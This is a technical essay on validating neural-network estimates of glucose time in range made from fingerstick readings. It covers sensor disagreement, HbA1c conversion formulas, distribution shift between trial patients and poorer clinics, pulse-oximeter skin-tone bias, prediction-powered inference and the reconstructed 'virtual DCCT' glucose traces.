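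Patients whose pumps adjusted insulin automatically from sensor readings needed 9 days of data to meet the 5-point standard, compared with 31 for other pump users and 40 for people who injected insulin. Automated pumps counteract many of the glucose swings that make one two-week period differ from another. The patients most likely to rely on fingersticks inject their insulin, so two weeks is a particularly short sample for them.

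These recording times are probably too short for some purposes, because each window was part of the 90 days against which Zoet and colleagues judged it. Camerlingo and colleagues show that such overlap understates the error by up to 11% when the window is a fifth of the full record. By the same reasoning, the understatement is about 18% for a 29-day window and 34% for a 51-day window. The overlap is harmless if the doctor wants to know about the 90 days that include the recording, but she needs a longer record to estimate the patient's usual control or predict the next three months.

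PACD-Net's average error of 4.7 points measures only how closely it matches the sensor over the same two weeks. If that error were independent of the 4.8-point difference between the two-week and three-month values, the combined error would be about 6.7 points. The true total may be somewhat lower, because a network that pulls unusual two-week values toward the average will sometimes bring them closer to the three-month value. A meter can cover the full three months because the patient can keep using it after returning a borrowed sensor. Five randomly timed fingersticks a day for 90 days would have a chance error of only 2.2 points, although habits such as never testing at night would bias the result as much as before.

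Gaps in the sensor record can also cause error. Yu, Umpierrez and Peng (2024), in *Time-In-Range Analyses of Functional Data Subject to Missing*, studied hospital patients, whose glucose tends to be high in the first days and then settle. Suppose a patient would spend 50% of the time in range on days one to three and 75% on days four to seven. If she goes home after three days, her recorded time in range is 50%, but over seven days it would have been 64%. Averaging only the available readings can therefore bias a study's results.

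Their correction estimates the share of patients in range at each moment and then averages over the week. It gives more weight to patients who were still being monitored when others with a similar history had left. This works for group averages, provided the recorded history explains who leaves early, but it can't recover an individual's missing days.

### HbA1c and the sensor's version of it

Average sensor glucose and HbA1c both claim to summarize a patient's control over recent months, and they often disagree. The glucose management indicator (GMI) converts the sensor average $\bar{g}$ into HbA1c units. It is an older, straight-line counterpart of the formula from Shah and colleagues:

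$$\text{GMI (\%)} = 3.31 + 0.02392\,\bar{g}$$

*Narrowing the A1c gap* compared GMI with laboratory HbA1c in 1,523 pairs of measurements from 477 people with type 1 diabetes in the Granada records and REPLACE-BG. The two differed by at least 0.5 points in 31% of pairs and by at least 1 point in 7%. A difference of 0.5 points can change whether a patient appears to need more insulin.

Fellinger, Rodewald and colleagues (2022), in *HbA1c and Glucose Management Indicator Discordance Associated with Obesity and Type 2 Diabetes*, found a larger average gap between HbA1c and GMI, 0.6 to 0.65 points, in 278 Viennese patients who all wore the first FreeStyle Libre. GMI was usually the lower of the two. The gap was wider in patients with worse glucose control, type 2 diabetes or a higher body mass index. Fellinger and colleagues suggest that poor circulation in fatty tissue may lower the sensor's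 readings, which would make the gap a sensor error, but patients may also differ in how readily glucose attaches to their hemoglobin.

The choice of sensor could produce much of a gap this size. At an average glucose of 160 mg/dL, a sensor that reads 10% low reduces GMI by 0.38 points. In CGMacros, the two sensor brands differed by 28 mg/dL in people with type 2 diabetes, which corresponds to 0.67 GMI points.

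If each person's gap were stable, a clinic could measure it once and correct for it afterward. The evidence is mixed. Sterner Isaksson and colleagues found that personal deviations persisted through two and a half years of trials. *Narrowing the A1c gap* grouped people by whether their HbA1c was at least 0.5 points above GMI, at least 0.5 below, or in between. From one pair of measurements to the next, 49% changed group. Only 42% of those who started in the high group and 47% of those in the low group stayed there. The paper concludes that the gap persists for a while but is unlikely to be permanent.

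The group changes are weaker evidence of instability than they look. People selected for an extreme first measurement tend to have a less extreme second one, because chance contributed to the first. If 60% of the variation in gaps came from permanent differences between people and the rest from noise at each visit, about 45% of an extreme group would still be in it next time, almost exactly what the study found. The gaps shrank slightly as more time passed (a correlation of −0.17). Permanent differences and noise alone would not produce that, so a small real drift seems likely.

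A person's last gap is useful either way. The study's adjusted formula predicts the next HbA1c as

$$-0.447 + 0.913\,\text{GMI} + 0.519\,(\text{last gap}) + 0.148\,(\text{last HbA1c})$$

The adjustment predicts an HbA1c of 7.5% for a patient whose GMI is 7.0% now and was also 7.0% when her HbA1c was last measured at 7.8%. About half of the last gap between HbA1c and GMI carries over directly into the prediction. Across all the pairs, the adjustment reduced the average error from 0.42 to 0.33 points. Adding which sensor each person wore to the model reduced it only to 0.32, perhaps because the wearer's last gap already includes any consistent offset in the sensor.

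### Whether a flawed standard is good enough

Someone could object that sensor errors don't matter for a model of time in range. The 70% target refers to sensor readings, and doctors use those readings to adjust treatment, so a model that predicts what the sensor would have shown gives them what they need. The manufacturer would be responsible for how well the sensor matches blood glucose.

If the sensor stays the same, a consistent offset mostly cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. A patient whose estimated time in range rises from 55% to 65% has therefore probably improved, even if both figures are several points too high. The same holds for a trial that compares two treatments using one brand of sensor in both groups.

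It works less well for a fixed target, because the target doesn't specify a brand. Pemberton and colleagues cite reviews of automated insulin pumps in which final time in range differed between systems by up to about 13 percentage points, while HbA1c differed by no more than 0.1. By Vigersky and McMahon's ratio, 13 points of time in range should correspond to about one percentage point of HbA1c. The pumps' algorithms and the patients may explain part of the mismatch, but a sensor's offset would produce the same pattern. An automated pump makes the offset harder to detect because it doses insulin using the same sensor that reports the result. If that sensor reads low, the pump can reach 70% time in range while the patient's real glucose stays high.

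The defense is weakest for low glucose, where the differences between sensors are as large as the limits. A network trained on Dexcom readings estimates time below range as a Dexcom would measure it. In the group that wore a Dexcom and a Libre together, 17 people were above the 4% limit according to the Libre. A perfect Dexcom-trained network would have placed all 17 within the limit.

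## Differences between the patients studied and the patients served

PACD-Net's average error of about 5 percentage points comes from patients in one American trial. It applies to a clinic in Mali or Indonesia only if the clinic's patients resemble the trial's patients in every way that affects the error. A difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in practice is called a distribution shift. Analysts can correct a study's error figures for a different mix of patients, but not for a change in how patients measure their glucose or in how their fingersticks relate to time in range.

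### Three kinds of shift

Let $z$ stand for a patient's recorded characteristics, such as age, diabetes type and treatment. Let $g$ be her full glucose trace over two weeks, which determines her time in range, and $x$ the fingersticks she takes in that period. In any group of patients, the probability of a particular combination is

$$p(z,g,x) = p(z)\;p(g \mid z)\;p(x \mid g,z)$$

Each factor can differ between the study and the clinic while the other two stay the same:

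- The patient mix, $p(z)$, changes if 90% of the study's patients use insulin pumps and 90% of the clinic's patients inject. Pump users still have the same glucose patterns and testing habits in both places, and so do people who inject.
- Measurement, $p(x \mid g,z)$, changes if the same glucose trace leads to different fingersticks. The invented patient who tested three times as often during lows had about 10% low readings and a true time below range of 3.5%. Where patients test at random times, 10% low readings means a time below range of about 10%. A network trained on patients like him would still estimate 3.5%.
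- The relation between fingersticks and the metric changes if similar patients have different glucose traces, which is a change in $p(g \mid z)$. Suppose everyone tests only before meals. In the study, glucose stays above 180 mg/dL for one hour after each of three daily meals, and in the clinic, where meals contain more starch, it stays there for two. The fingersticks look the same, but time in range is 12.5 points lower in the clinic.

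The classification depends on what the study recorded. If the study had recorded each patient's diet and included enough people who ate starchy meals, the last example would count as a change in patient mix.

### Reweighting a study

To correct for a different patient mix, an analyst gives each study patient a weight:

$$w(z) = \frac{p_{\text{clinic}}(z)}{p_{\text{study}}(z)}$$

Let $L$ be the absolute or squared error for one patient. Then

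$$E_{\text{clinic}}[L] = \sum_z p_{\text{clinic}}(z)\,E[L \mid z] = \sum_z p_{\text{study}}(z)\,w(z)\,E[L \mid z] = E_{\text{study}}[wL]$$

Reweighting works only if $E[L \mid z]$, the average error among patients with the same characteristics $z$, is the same in the study and the clinic. A change in measurement or in the relation gives the clinic different values of $E[L \mid z]$, which the study did not observe. Reweighting can only average the study's values in new proportions, so if the average error in every group of study patients is between 4 and 8 points, every weighted average will be too, even if the true average in the clinic is 15.

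In principle, weights based on fingersticks and time in range together could correct for all three changes. But calculating them would require paired data from the clinic, and the analyst could use those data to measure the error directly.

Simulation can account for some differences in measurement between the study and the clinic. If researchers know when the clinic's patients test their glucose, they can keep only the study's sensor readings from matching times and score the model on those. They would also need to know how often those patients test because of symptoms, and that depends on glucose levels that nobody in the clinic has recorded.

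Reweighting also has a cost. Take a hypothetical study of 200 patients, in which 180 pump users have an average error of 5 points and 20 people who inject have an average error of 8. The study's overall figure is 5.3 points. For a clinic where 90% of patients inject, each pump user gets a weight of 1/9 and each person who injects gets a weight of 9, which raises the figure to 7.7. Most of that result now rests on 20 people. The effective sample size is roughly

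$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{200^2}{1622} \approx 25$$

If the errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the bias rises from 0.6 points to 1.6.

With many characteristics, the groups become too small to count. Analysts can instead pool the two sets of patients and train a classifier to estimate the probability $q$ that a patient comes from the clinic. The weight is then

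$$w = \frac{n_{\text{study}}}{n_{\text{clinic}}}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This takes no reference data from the clinic, only the characteristics of its patients.

The method fails when some of the clinic's patients have no counterpart in the study, because the weight formula then divides by zero. The effective sample size does not reveal this problem, since it is calculated only from study patients. Suppose 40% of a clinic's patients have type 2 diabetes and the study had none, while the other 60% match the study exactly. Every study patient gets the same weight, and the effective sample size stays at 200. If the network's average error is 5 points among the matched patients, its average error across the whole clinic is 5 points if it is equally accurate in patients with type 2 diabetes, but 11 points if its average error in those patients is 20.

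An analyst could avoid dividing by zero by leaving diabetes type out of $z$, but would then be assuming that errors are the same in people with type 2 diabetes as in people with type 1 of similar age and HbA1c.

### From REPLACE-BG to a clinic without sensors

Lei and colleagues call PACD-Net "a reliable and robust solution". They propose both networks for poorer countries, but neither paper includes a test in one. In this table, the trial column lists facts, and the clinic column describes a plausible case.

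| Difference | REPLACE-BG | Clinic without sensors | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes type | Type 1 only | Mostly type 2 | Patient mix, partly without counterparts |
| Treatment | Insulin pumps only | Injections or tablets | Patient mix, without counterparts |
| Testing habits | Frequent tests by people wearing a sensor | Fewer tests, limited by the cost of strips | Measurement |
| Meters | One model for everyone | Several brands | Measurement |
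| Diet | American diets, which neither network receives as an input | Local diets | Relation |

What follows is reasoning about how each difference would affect the estimates, since no measurements exist.

Type 2 diabetes might be easier for the networks in some ways, because glucose usually swings less than in type 1 and patients who take no insulin have few lows. But when glucose is steady and close to a limit, a small error moves many readings across it. For example, if a patient's glucose averages 175 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 35 mg/dL, and its logarithm is normally distributed, a meter that reads 5% high lowers her apparent time in range from 60% to 50%. The same meter error lowered time in range by about five percentage points for the patient with typical REPLACE-BG values.

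Shrinkage would add an upward bias if the clinic's patients had worse control than the patients used for training. For example, a network with an R² of 0.68, close to PACD-Net's published average, might be trained on patients who average 63% time in range. If the clinic's patients actually average 45% and the shrinkage formula still holds, their estimates will average about 51%, six points too high.

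Differences in insulin treatment matter most at night. A pump delivers small doses of fast-acting insulin around the clock. Many people who inject take a slower insulin at bedtime, and some older types have their strongest effect a few hours later, while the patient is asleep. A network that has learned from pump users to infer overnight glucose from daytime fingersticks could miss the resulting lows. Some of the other studies in the networks' training data may include people who inject, which could improve the estimates, but the published tests would still contain no error figure for these patients.

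Even with the same diabetes and treatment, patients without a sensor would test differently, because they have no sensor readings to prompt a test. Someone rationing strips might test only before breakfast and miss most lows, or test only when she feels unwell and make lows look too common. These habits bias the record in opposite directions, so no single correction suits a clinic with both kinds of patient. A mismatch in the number of readings also causes errors, as DPA-Net's 20-point error after training on dense records showed.

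In REPLACE-BG, part of any meter error canceled out because it also affected the sensor, so the trial's design hid some of the error's effect. In a clinic, the full meter error would go into the estimate. Heat and humidity can also damage test strips, and the simulated fingersticks used in training did not include the resulting errors.

Diet could have a large effect, as the 12.5-point difference in the meal example suggests, but the effect depends on when patients test. Patients who test two hours after eating would record many of the peaks, and the network could account for them.

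The trial excluded people whose glucose was below 60 mg/dL more than 10% of the time. Identifying them requires a sensor, so a clinic without one can't tell which of its patients the trial would have excluded. Underestimating time below range is most dangerous for these patients.

### An HbA1c formula in Pune

Nobody has measured how the networks perform in a poorer country, but researchers in India have tested a much simpler model there. Clinicians use a standard formula, published by Nathan and colleagues in 2008, to estimate HbA1c from average glucose. For an average sensor glucose of $\bar{g}$ in mg/dL, it is

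$$\text{HbA1c (\%)} = \frac{46.7 + 1.05\,\bar{g}}{28.7}$$

The factor of 1.05 converts glucose in the interstitial fluid to glucose in the blood.

*Evaluation of HbA1c from CGM traces in an Indian population* (Majumdar, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2023) compared the formula's results with laboratory HbA1c for 128 people at two centers in Pune, of whom 94 had diabetes, 15 had prediabetes and 19 had neither. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The researchers then fitted two replacement equations to 80 of the 112 sufficiently complete sensor records and tested both on the other 32.

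One equation kept the standard form but raised the factor from 1.05 to 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.12 to 1.22. The other was a new linear equation. At an average sensor glucose of 150 mg/dL, the standard formula gives an HbA1c of 7.1%, and the new equations give 7.7% and 8.1%. A doctor relying on the standard formula would estimate that a patient was just above the 7% target, although people in Pune with that sensor average typically had an HbA1c well above it.

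In the 32 test patients, neither new equation's average estimate differed detectably from the laboratory average, but with so few people, an average offset of up to about 0.4 points could have gone unnoticed. The equations were still inaccurate for individual patients. For the straight-line equation, the range expected to contain 95% of patients was about 4.4 points wide, so someone with an estimate of 8.1% could have a true HbA1c anywhere from 5.8% to 10.3%. Majumdar and colleagues recommend the new equations for population studies but call none of the models reliable enough for individual patients.

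The study can't identify which kind of shift caused the failure. Raising the factor to 1.17 assumes that the sensors read about 10% lower, relative to blood, than the standard formula allows for. Sensor brands differ by about that much, so a change in measurement could explain the whole failure. But the same adjustment would also correct for a difference in how readily glucose attaches to hemoglobin, which would be a change in the relation. Two earlier studies cited by Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the sensor isn't the whole explanation. Both used the FreeStyle Libre, but the standard formula overestimated HbA1c in people with type 1 diabetes in one study and underestimated it in Chinese patients in the other.

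### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The reference is a laboratory analysis of arterial blood. Manufacturers calibrate the device on healthy volunteers, lowering their oxygen levels under controlled conditions while taking arterial samples. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so a calibration based mainly on light-skinned volunteers may be less accurate for people with darker skin.

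Laboratory studies suggest that some oximeters differ in accuracy between people with light and dark skin, especially at low oxygen saturation, according to the US FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). An expert panel that the agency convened in 2022 concluded that the difference puts patients with dark skin at greater risk. The panel also said that other factors, such as poor circulation, explain part of the difference.

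The consequences may extend to sleep medicine. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a Mass General Brigham study of people whose breathing repeatedly falters during sleep. The researchers identified breathing events from airflow and checked which also met a standard oxygen criterion. Oxygen-based scoring found roughly 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white ones. If a white patient scored 18 events an hour, a Black patient with the same airflow record would score about 14, below the usual cutoff of 15 for moderate apnea. The study compared people by race, not measured skin tone, so it can't attribute the whole gap to pigment.

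The draft guidance, issued on January 7, 2025, recommends testing each new oximeter on at least 150 healthy adults with at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings. Researchers would divide participants into three groups using a ten-level skin tone scale, with at least a quarter of them in each group. The device should then meet these limits:

| Measure | Recommended limit |
|---|---|
| RMSE over all participants | Under 3 percentage points |
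| Largest difference in bias between skin tone groups, at 70–85% saturation | Under 3.5 points |
| The same difference, above 85% saturation | Under 1.5 points |

These are limits for passing the test, not measurements of current devices' errors. The limits on bias matter because the overall RMSE can be acceptable even when the error in one group is large. Suppose an oximeter reads 3 points too high for the darkest quarter of participants, has no bias for anyone else, and has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its RMSE is $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.25 \times 3^2}$, or 2.5 points, which is within the RMSE limit. But a patient in the darkest group whose true saturation is 88% would typically get a reading of 91%. Above 85% saturation, the 3-point difference in bias is twice the recommended limit.

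Researchers can properly measure an oximeter's error on dark skin by enrolling enough people with dark skin. But healthy volunteers still don't represent very sick patients with weak circulation well. The draft suggests testing those conditions with an electronic simulator, although it notes that simulators may not reproduce everything that affects an oximeter.

Nearly two years later, the guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even a final version would not be binding on manufacturers. According to MedTech Dive, the agency has also asked companies to test oximeters already on the market and plans to publish a list of those that perform equally well across skin tones.

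### Why failures stay hidden

Researchers could find both failures because they had a reference to compare with. Laboratories in Pune routinely measure HbA1c, and hospitals can take arterial blood. But checking an estimate of time in range requires a sensor, which the clinics that most need the estimate can't afford. Wealthier clinics have little use for the networks, though they could easily test them on their own patients.

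The few sensor records from poorer countries may be misleading, because patients who buy their own sensors are richer than most and can probably afford more test strips and a wider choice of insulin. A network could work well for them and badly for other patients at the same clinic. Research grants can pay for other patients' sensors, as one did for 50 participants in Pune.

Ordinary care is also unlikely to expose an error. If a network underestimates a patient's time below range and she later has a severe low, her doctor could attribute it to many other causes, such as a missed meal or a wrong dose. Eye damage from high glucose takes years to appear. The estimate won't look suspicious either, because DPA-Net's softmax function produces three positive shares that sum to 100% for any input.

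### Checks that need no reference

A clinic can compare its fingersticks with those used in training by number per day, time of day, and the average and spread of the values. The classifier used for reweighting can compare many features at once. If it easily distinguishes the clinic's records from the training records, the network is running on data unlike its training data.

Such monitoring is cheap and catches gross faults, such as mismatched units. Many meters display glucose in millimoles per liter, so a normal reading might appear as 8.3 instead of 150, and a network that takes inputs in mg/dL would treat it as a fatal low. Monitoring would also show that patients had stopped testing at night or had run out of strips.

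A check based on fingersticks alone can't detect a change that leaves the fingersticks looking the same. In the meal example, the study and the clinic have identical records, but their time in range differs by 12.5 points. The check can also flag harmless differences. It would immediately flag a clinic whose patients test twice a day, but the staff already know that their patients test less often than those in the trial. They need to know whether the average error is 6 points or 16, and the inputs don't contain that information.

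Another option is to run several networks trained from different random starting weights and flag patients for whom their estimates differ. A difference is a useful warning, but similar estimates are only weak evidence of accuracy, because the networks all learned from the same studies and can share the same mistake about people who inject insulin.

HbA1c gives an independent check on the clinic's average. If the estimates suggest much better control than the laboratory results do, something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the conversion between them. In Pune, people with a given sensor average had an HbA1c about 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points higher than the standard formula predicts. By Vigersky and McMahon's ratio, that corresponds to 8 to 12 percentage points of time in range. A perfect network could therefore appear to overestimate time in range by that much, and one that underestimated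 it by the same amount could appear correct. HbA1c is also little help with lows, as the Swedish data showed.

With DPA-Net, a clinic could also withhold some fingerstick readings from the network and compare them with its reconstructed glucose curve at those times. Because the readings come from the clinic's own patients and meters, this check could reveal a poor reconstruction that input monitoring would miss. But it tests the curve only when patients already prick their fingers, and a consistent meter error would affect both the curve and the withheld readings. Patients rarely test at night, so the check would reveal very little about those hours unless the clinic could borrow a few sensors.

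## Validation when few or no patients have reference data

A clinic that borrows 100 sensors can measure how far off a network's estimates are for its own patients. What it learns depends on which patients wear the sensors and whether it wants an average across all patients or a reliable figure for each one. Researchers can't use sensors this way for some studies, such as the DCCT, which ended before CGMs came on the market. They have had to reconstruct its participants' glucose and argue that the reconstruction is good enough.

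### Correcting an average with 100 sensors

Suppose a health service wants to know the average time in range of 10,000 patients who test with fingersticks. It runs a network on everyone's readings from the same two weeks, and the estimates average 62%. It also picks 100 of the patients at random and lends each a sensor for those two weeks. Among these 100, time in range measured by the sensors averages 5 percentage points lower than the network's estimates for the same patients. The service subtracts 5 points from 62% and reports 57%.

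With $N$ patients in total and $n$ wearing sensors, the calculation is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{y}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

Survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) revived the idea for machine learning and extended it to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on estimating how well decision policies perform, also uses this formula for an average.

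The method doesn't require an accurate network. If the estimates are too high by some average amount, the second term is expected to be that amount with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore make no assumptions about the algorithm behind the predictions. Accuracy affects only the precision of the result. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 13 points and the errors have one of 6, the standard error is

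$$\sqrt{\frac{13^2}{10{,}000} + \frac{6^2}{100}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

If the service ignored the network and averaged the 100 sensor results, the standard error would be 1.4 points. This assumes that the network's errors are unrelated to its estimates, which gives true time in range a standard deviation of $\sqrt{13^2 + 6^2}$, or 14.3 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.6 points with sensors alone would take about 540 sensors.

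Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 patients, so running the network on another 10,000 would barely reduce it. Without any sensors, the service would have reported 62%, which was wrong by 5 points, with a standard error of only 0.13 points.

A poor network can do harm. If its errors had a standard deviation of 16 points, larger than the 14.3-point spread in time in range itself, the corrected average would have a standard error of 1.6 points, worse than using the sensors alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, $\lambda$, on the network's contribution:

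$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{y}_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{y}_i\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 uses only the sensors. The data determine the value in between that minimizes the standard error. For the poor network, this value is about 0.35, which lowers the standard error to 1.36 points, slightly less than with the sensors alone.

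The service might also want to train or adjust a network using its 100 sensor records. It can't then measure the network's errors on the same patients, because a network fits the patients it was trained on better than it fits others. Holding back half of them for the correction would waste scarce data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) avoids this by rotating which patients are held back. The service could split them into ten groups of ten, train ten networks that each leave out a different group, and measure each network's errors on the group it left out. In the paper, this consistently gave more precise results than setting aside a fixed share of patients.

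The same correction works for the share of patients below some threshold, but the gain can be much smaller. In the earlier shrinkage example, 16% of patients were truly below 50% time in range, but only 11% of the estimates were. With 100 sensors, the service could estimate this gap of five percentage points and add it to the 11%. The standard error would be about 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 from the sensors alone. The gain is small because the network puts many patients near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

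None of this corrects an individual patient's estimate. If a patient's estimate is 70%, subtracting the average error of 5 points gives 65%, but her true value could easily be 53% or 77%. The subtraction makes some patients' estimates worse. For example, the network's estimates might be 10 points too high on average for the half of patients who inject insulin and right on average for the half who take tablets. Subtracting 5 points from every estimate would correct the average for the service, but the estimates would still average 5 points too high for patients who inject and would now average 5 points too low for patients on tablets.

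### Who gets the sensors

The guarantee depends on random selection, which is hard to maintain in a clinic. Staff with 100 sensors will want to give them to the patients who seem most in need. Suppose the network has no overall bias but its estimates shrink toward the average, as in the earlier example, where patients with a true time in range of 45% got estimates of about 51%. If the sensors go to patients like these, the service would conclude that the network overestimates by 6 points and would lower a correct average of 65% to 59%.

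Asking for volunteers causes a different error. People who agree to wear a sensor are probably also more willing to prick their fingers, so the network has more readings from each of them. Its estimates may be accurate for volunteers but 5 points too high for everyone else, and the service would then find no bias and make no correction. Reweighting can adjust for recorded differences, such as age or treatment, but few clinics record how willing a patient is to take readings.

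Missing data can also bias a randomly selected sample. If 20 of the 100 chosen patients refuse the sensor or take it off, and their average error differs by 10 points from that of the other 80, the correction will be wrong by 2 points, more than three times the standard error. A service couldn't detect this from the 80 completed records. Spending money on reaching those 20 patients would often be better than buying more sensors.

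The sensor's display should be hidden, as it was in the first part of REPLACE-BG's run-in. Otherwise patients will see their glucose and change what they eat, how much insulin they take, and when they test. The service would then measure the network's error in people who act on CGM readings.

Random selection doesn't require everyone to have the same chance. The service can favor some patients as long as it knows each patient's probability of selection, $\pi_i$, and every patient has some chance. The correction becomes

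$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{\pi_i}$$

This lets a clinic send more sensors to the patients it worries about, and it can also improve precision. Suppose the network's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points among 9,000 patients who take tablets and 15 points among 1,000 who inject insulin. A simple random sample of 100 patients would include only about ten who inject. The most precise allocation is proportional to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation, which gives 71 sensors to patients on tablets and 29 to those who inject. The standard error falls from 0.61 points to 0.51, and nearly three times as many sensors go to the patients for whom the network is least reliable.

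### What small samples can show about one patient

A doctor treating one patient needs to know how large the error could be for that patient. Limits of agreement show this if the errors roughly follow a bell curve, but small samples estimate the limits imprecisely because each has a standard error of about $s\sqrt{3/n}$. With 20 sensors and errors that have a standard deviation of 6 points, if the upper limit is estimated at 12 points, the true limit could be anywhere from about 7 to 17.

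Conformal prediction gives intervals without assuming a bell curve. The service ranks the absolute errors of its $n$ sensor patients from smallest to largest and takes the error at position

$$k = \lceil 0.95\,(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Calling that error $q$, the interval for a new patient is her estimate plus or minus $q$. With 100 sensors, $k$ is 96, so $q$ is the fifth-largest error.

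If the new patient is just like the others, her unknown error is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 errors. The chance that it is no larger than $q$ is therefore 96/101, or just over 95%. With fewer than 19 sensor patients, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the method can't give a 95% interval.

The 95% coverage is an average over all the samples the service might have drawn. By chance, the interval from any one sample of sensor patients may cover more or less than 95% of the remaining patients. The table shows how this variation and the other margins shrink with more sensors, assuming errors with a standard deviation of 6 points.

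| Patients with sensors | 95% margin for the bias (points) | 95% margin for each limit of agreement (points) | Error used as $q$ | Likely true coverage of a "95%" conformal interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±2.6 | ±4.6 | Largest | 83% to almost 100% |
| 50 | ±1.7 | ±2.9 | 2nd largest | 89% to 99% |
| 100 | ±1.2 | ±2.0 | 5th largest | 90% to 98% |
| 400 | ±0.6 | ±1.0 | 20th largest | 93% to 97% |

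A hundred sensors are therefore enough for a useful statement about individuals, but the interval may be wide. If the errors follow a bell curve and have no bias, $q$ will be about 12 points, so the conformal interval will be as wide as the limits of agreement, though more trustworthy. For time below range, PACD-Net's average error of 1.6 points suggests a $q$ of roughly 4. A patient with an estimate of 2% would get an interval from 0% to 6%, so her doctor couldn't tell whether she is within the 4% limit.

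Conformal intervals also assume that patients are exchangeable, meaning that the new patient could just as well have been one of those who wore a sensor. Random selection makes this true for the service's other patients over the same period. The assumption won't hold next year if the price of strips has doubled, or at a clinic in another country that adopts the same interval.

Even when patients are exchangeable, the coverage is an average over all patients and can differ between groups. An interval could cover 99% of the 9,000 patients on tablets and only 59% of the 1,000 who inject, and the total would still be 95%. The service can calculate a separate interval for each group, but each group then needs at least 19 sensors. The 29 people who inject in the example above would be enough, and $q$ would be the largest of their errors.

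### Rebuilding the glucose of a 1980s trial

Lending sensors to patients cannot help with the DCCT, which ran from 1983 to 1993 at 29 centers in the United States and Canada (Lorenzi, Braffett and colleagues, 2015, *Quality Control Measures over 30 Years in a Multicenter Clinical Study*). The trial randomized 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 13 to 39, who had few or no complications. The intensive group took at least three insulin injections a day or used a pump, and adjusted their doses based on frequent fingersticks. The conventional group received the standard care of the time.

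For both groups in the trial, a central laboratory measured HbA1c at least every three months, and specialists graded photographs of each participant's retinas every six months. Once every three months, participants also collected seven fingerstick samples in a single day, before and 90 minutes after each meal and at bedtime, with none taken overnight.

In January 2025, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia and other institutions published the "virtual DCCT", in which they used machine learning to create CGM traces for 1,440 participants over their whole time in the trial. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *AI-driven virtual CGM data boosts understanding of T1D risks* (2025), the researchers modeled how much each participant's glucose varied and matched the seven-point profiles to archived glucose traces. They then filled in the days with "motifs", typical daily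 patterns that earlier work had identified in CGM data. Each HbA1c measurement got a trace covering the 14 days before it, with 576 readings for every fingerstick in a profile.

Time in range calculated from the traces was above 60% in the intensive group and below 40% in the conventional group, according to HealthDay's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Can Predict Microvascular Complications in Type 1 Diabetes* (2025). Time in range predicted damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves about as well as HbA1c did. The University of Virginia's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Data Predicts Type 1 Diabetes Complications* (2025) reports similar results for other metrics from the traces, including time in tight range (70 to 140 mg/dL) and time above 250 mg/dL.

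Kovatchev says there is reluctance to accept CGM metrics as outcomes in drug trials because no CGM study has been as large and long as the DCCT. The UVA Center for Diabetes Technology, which he directs, had also planned the project to give credibility to trials that use simulated data.

### Checks on the virtual traces

The trial collected no sensor data, so the traces can only be checked indirectly. The gap between the treatment groups is weak evidence for the traces. The two groups had very different HbA1c values, and HbA1c was an input to the traces, so almost any reasonable procedure would have reproduced the gap.

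One component, the set of motifs, has passed a stricter test. The motifs come from *A Data-Driven Approach to Classifying Daily Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Time Series* (2022), which describes a finite set of daily patterns and a method for assigning real days to them. The method classified 99.0% of the 42,595 days in a test set. This is good evidence that real days resemble the motifs, but the classifier had a full day of CGM readings, and choosing the right motif from seven fingersticks is much harder.

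A convincing test of the whole procedure would use modern patients who have an HbA1c result, a seven-point profile and CGM data. Researchers would set aside the CGM data, build virtual traces from the other two measurements, and compare them with the real traces. No such comparison appears in the accounts from the University of Virginia, HealthDay and Pharmaceutical Technology. In a 2026 abstract on severe low glucose in the virtual DCCT, Bilal, Horton and Kovatchev refer to "previously validated methods" without describing the validation.

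Other studies give a rough idea of the likely errors. In the Swedish register, estimating time in range from HbA1c left a typical error of about 13 percentage points. Estimating it from seven readings would give a chance error of about 19 points for someone whose time in range is 41%. If the two errors were independent, the best combination of both estimates would still have a typical error of about 11 points for one participant in one fortnight. The true error could be higher, because readings from one day represent a fortnight poorly, or lower if the procedure also uses neighboring profiles. Random errors matter much less in averages over hundreds of people and several years, so the traces are far more credible for comparing groups than for describing an individual.

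The same university has run this kind of check on another method, which simulates how a patient's glucose would have changed under a different insulin treatment. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* compares simulated results with those of a real trial of automated insulin pumps. With one type of control, average time in range was 84.9% in the simulation and 84.3% in the trial. With the other, it was 76.6% and 77.4%. Time below range failed the equivalence test. This suggests that the virtual DCCT's estimates of low glucose would also be its weakest, but the comparison doesn't validate the virtual DCCT, which has much less data to work from.

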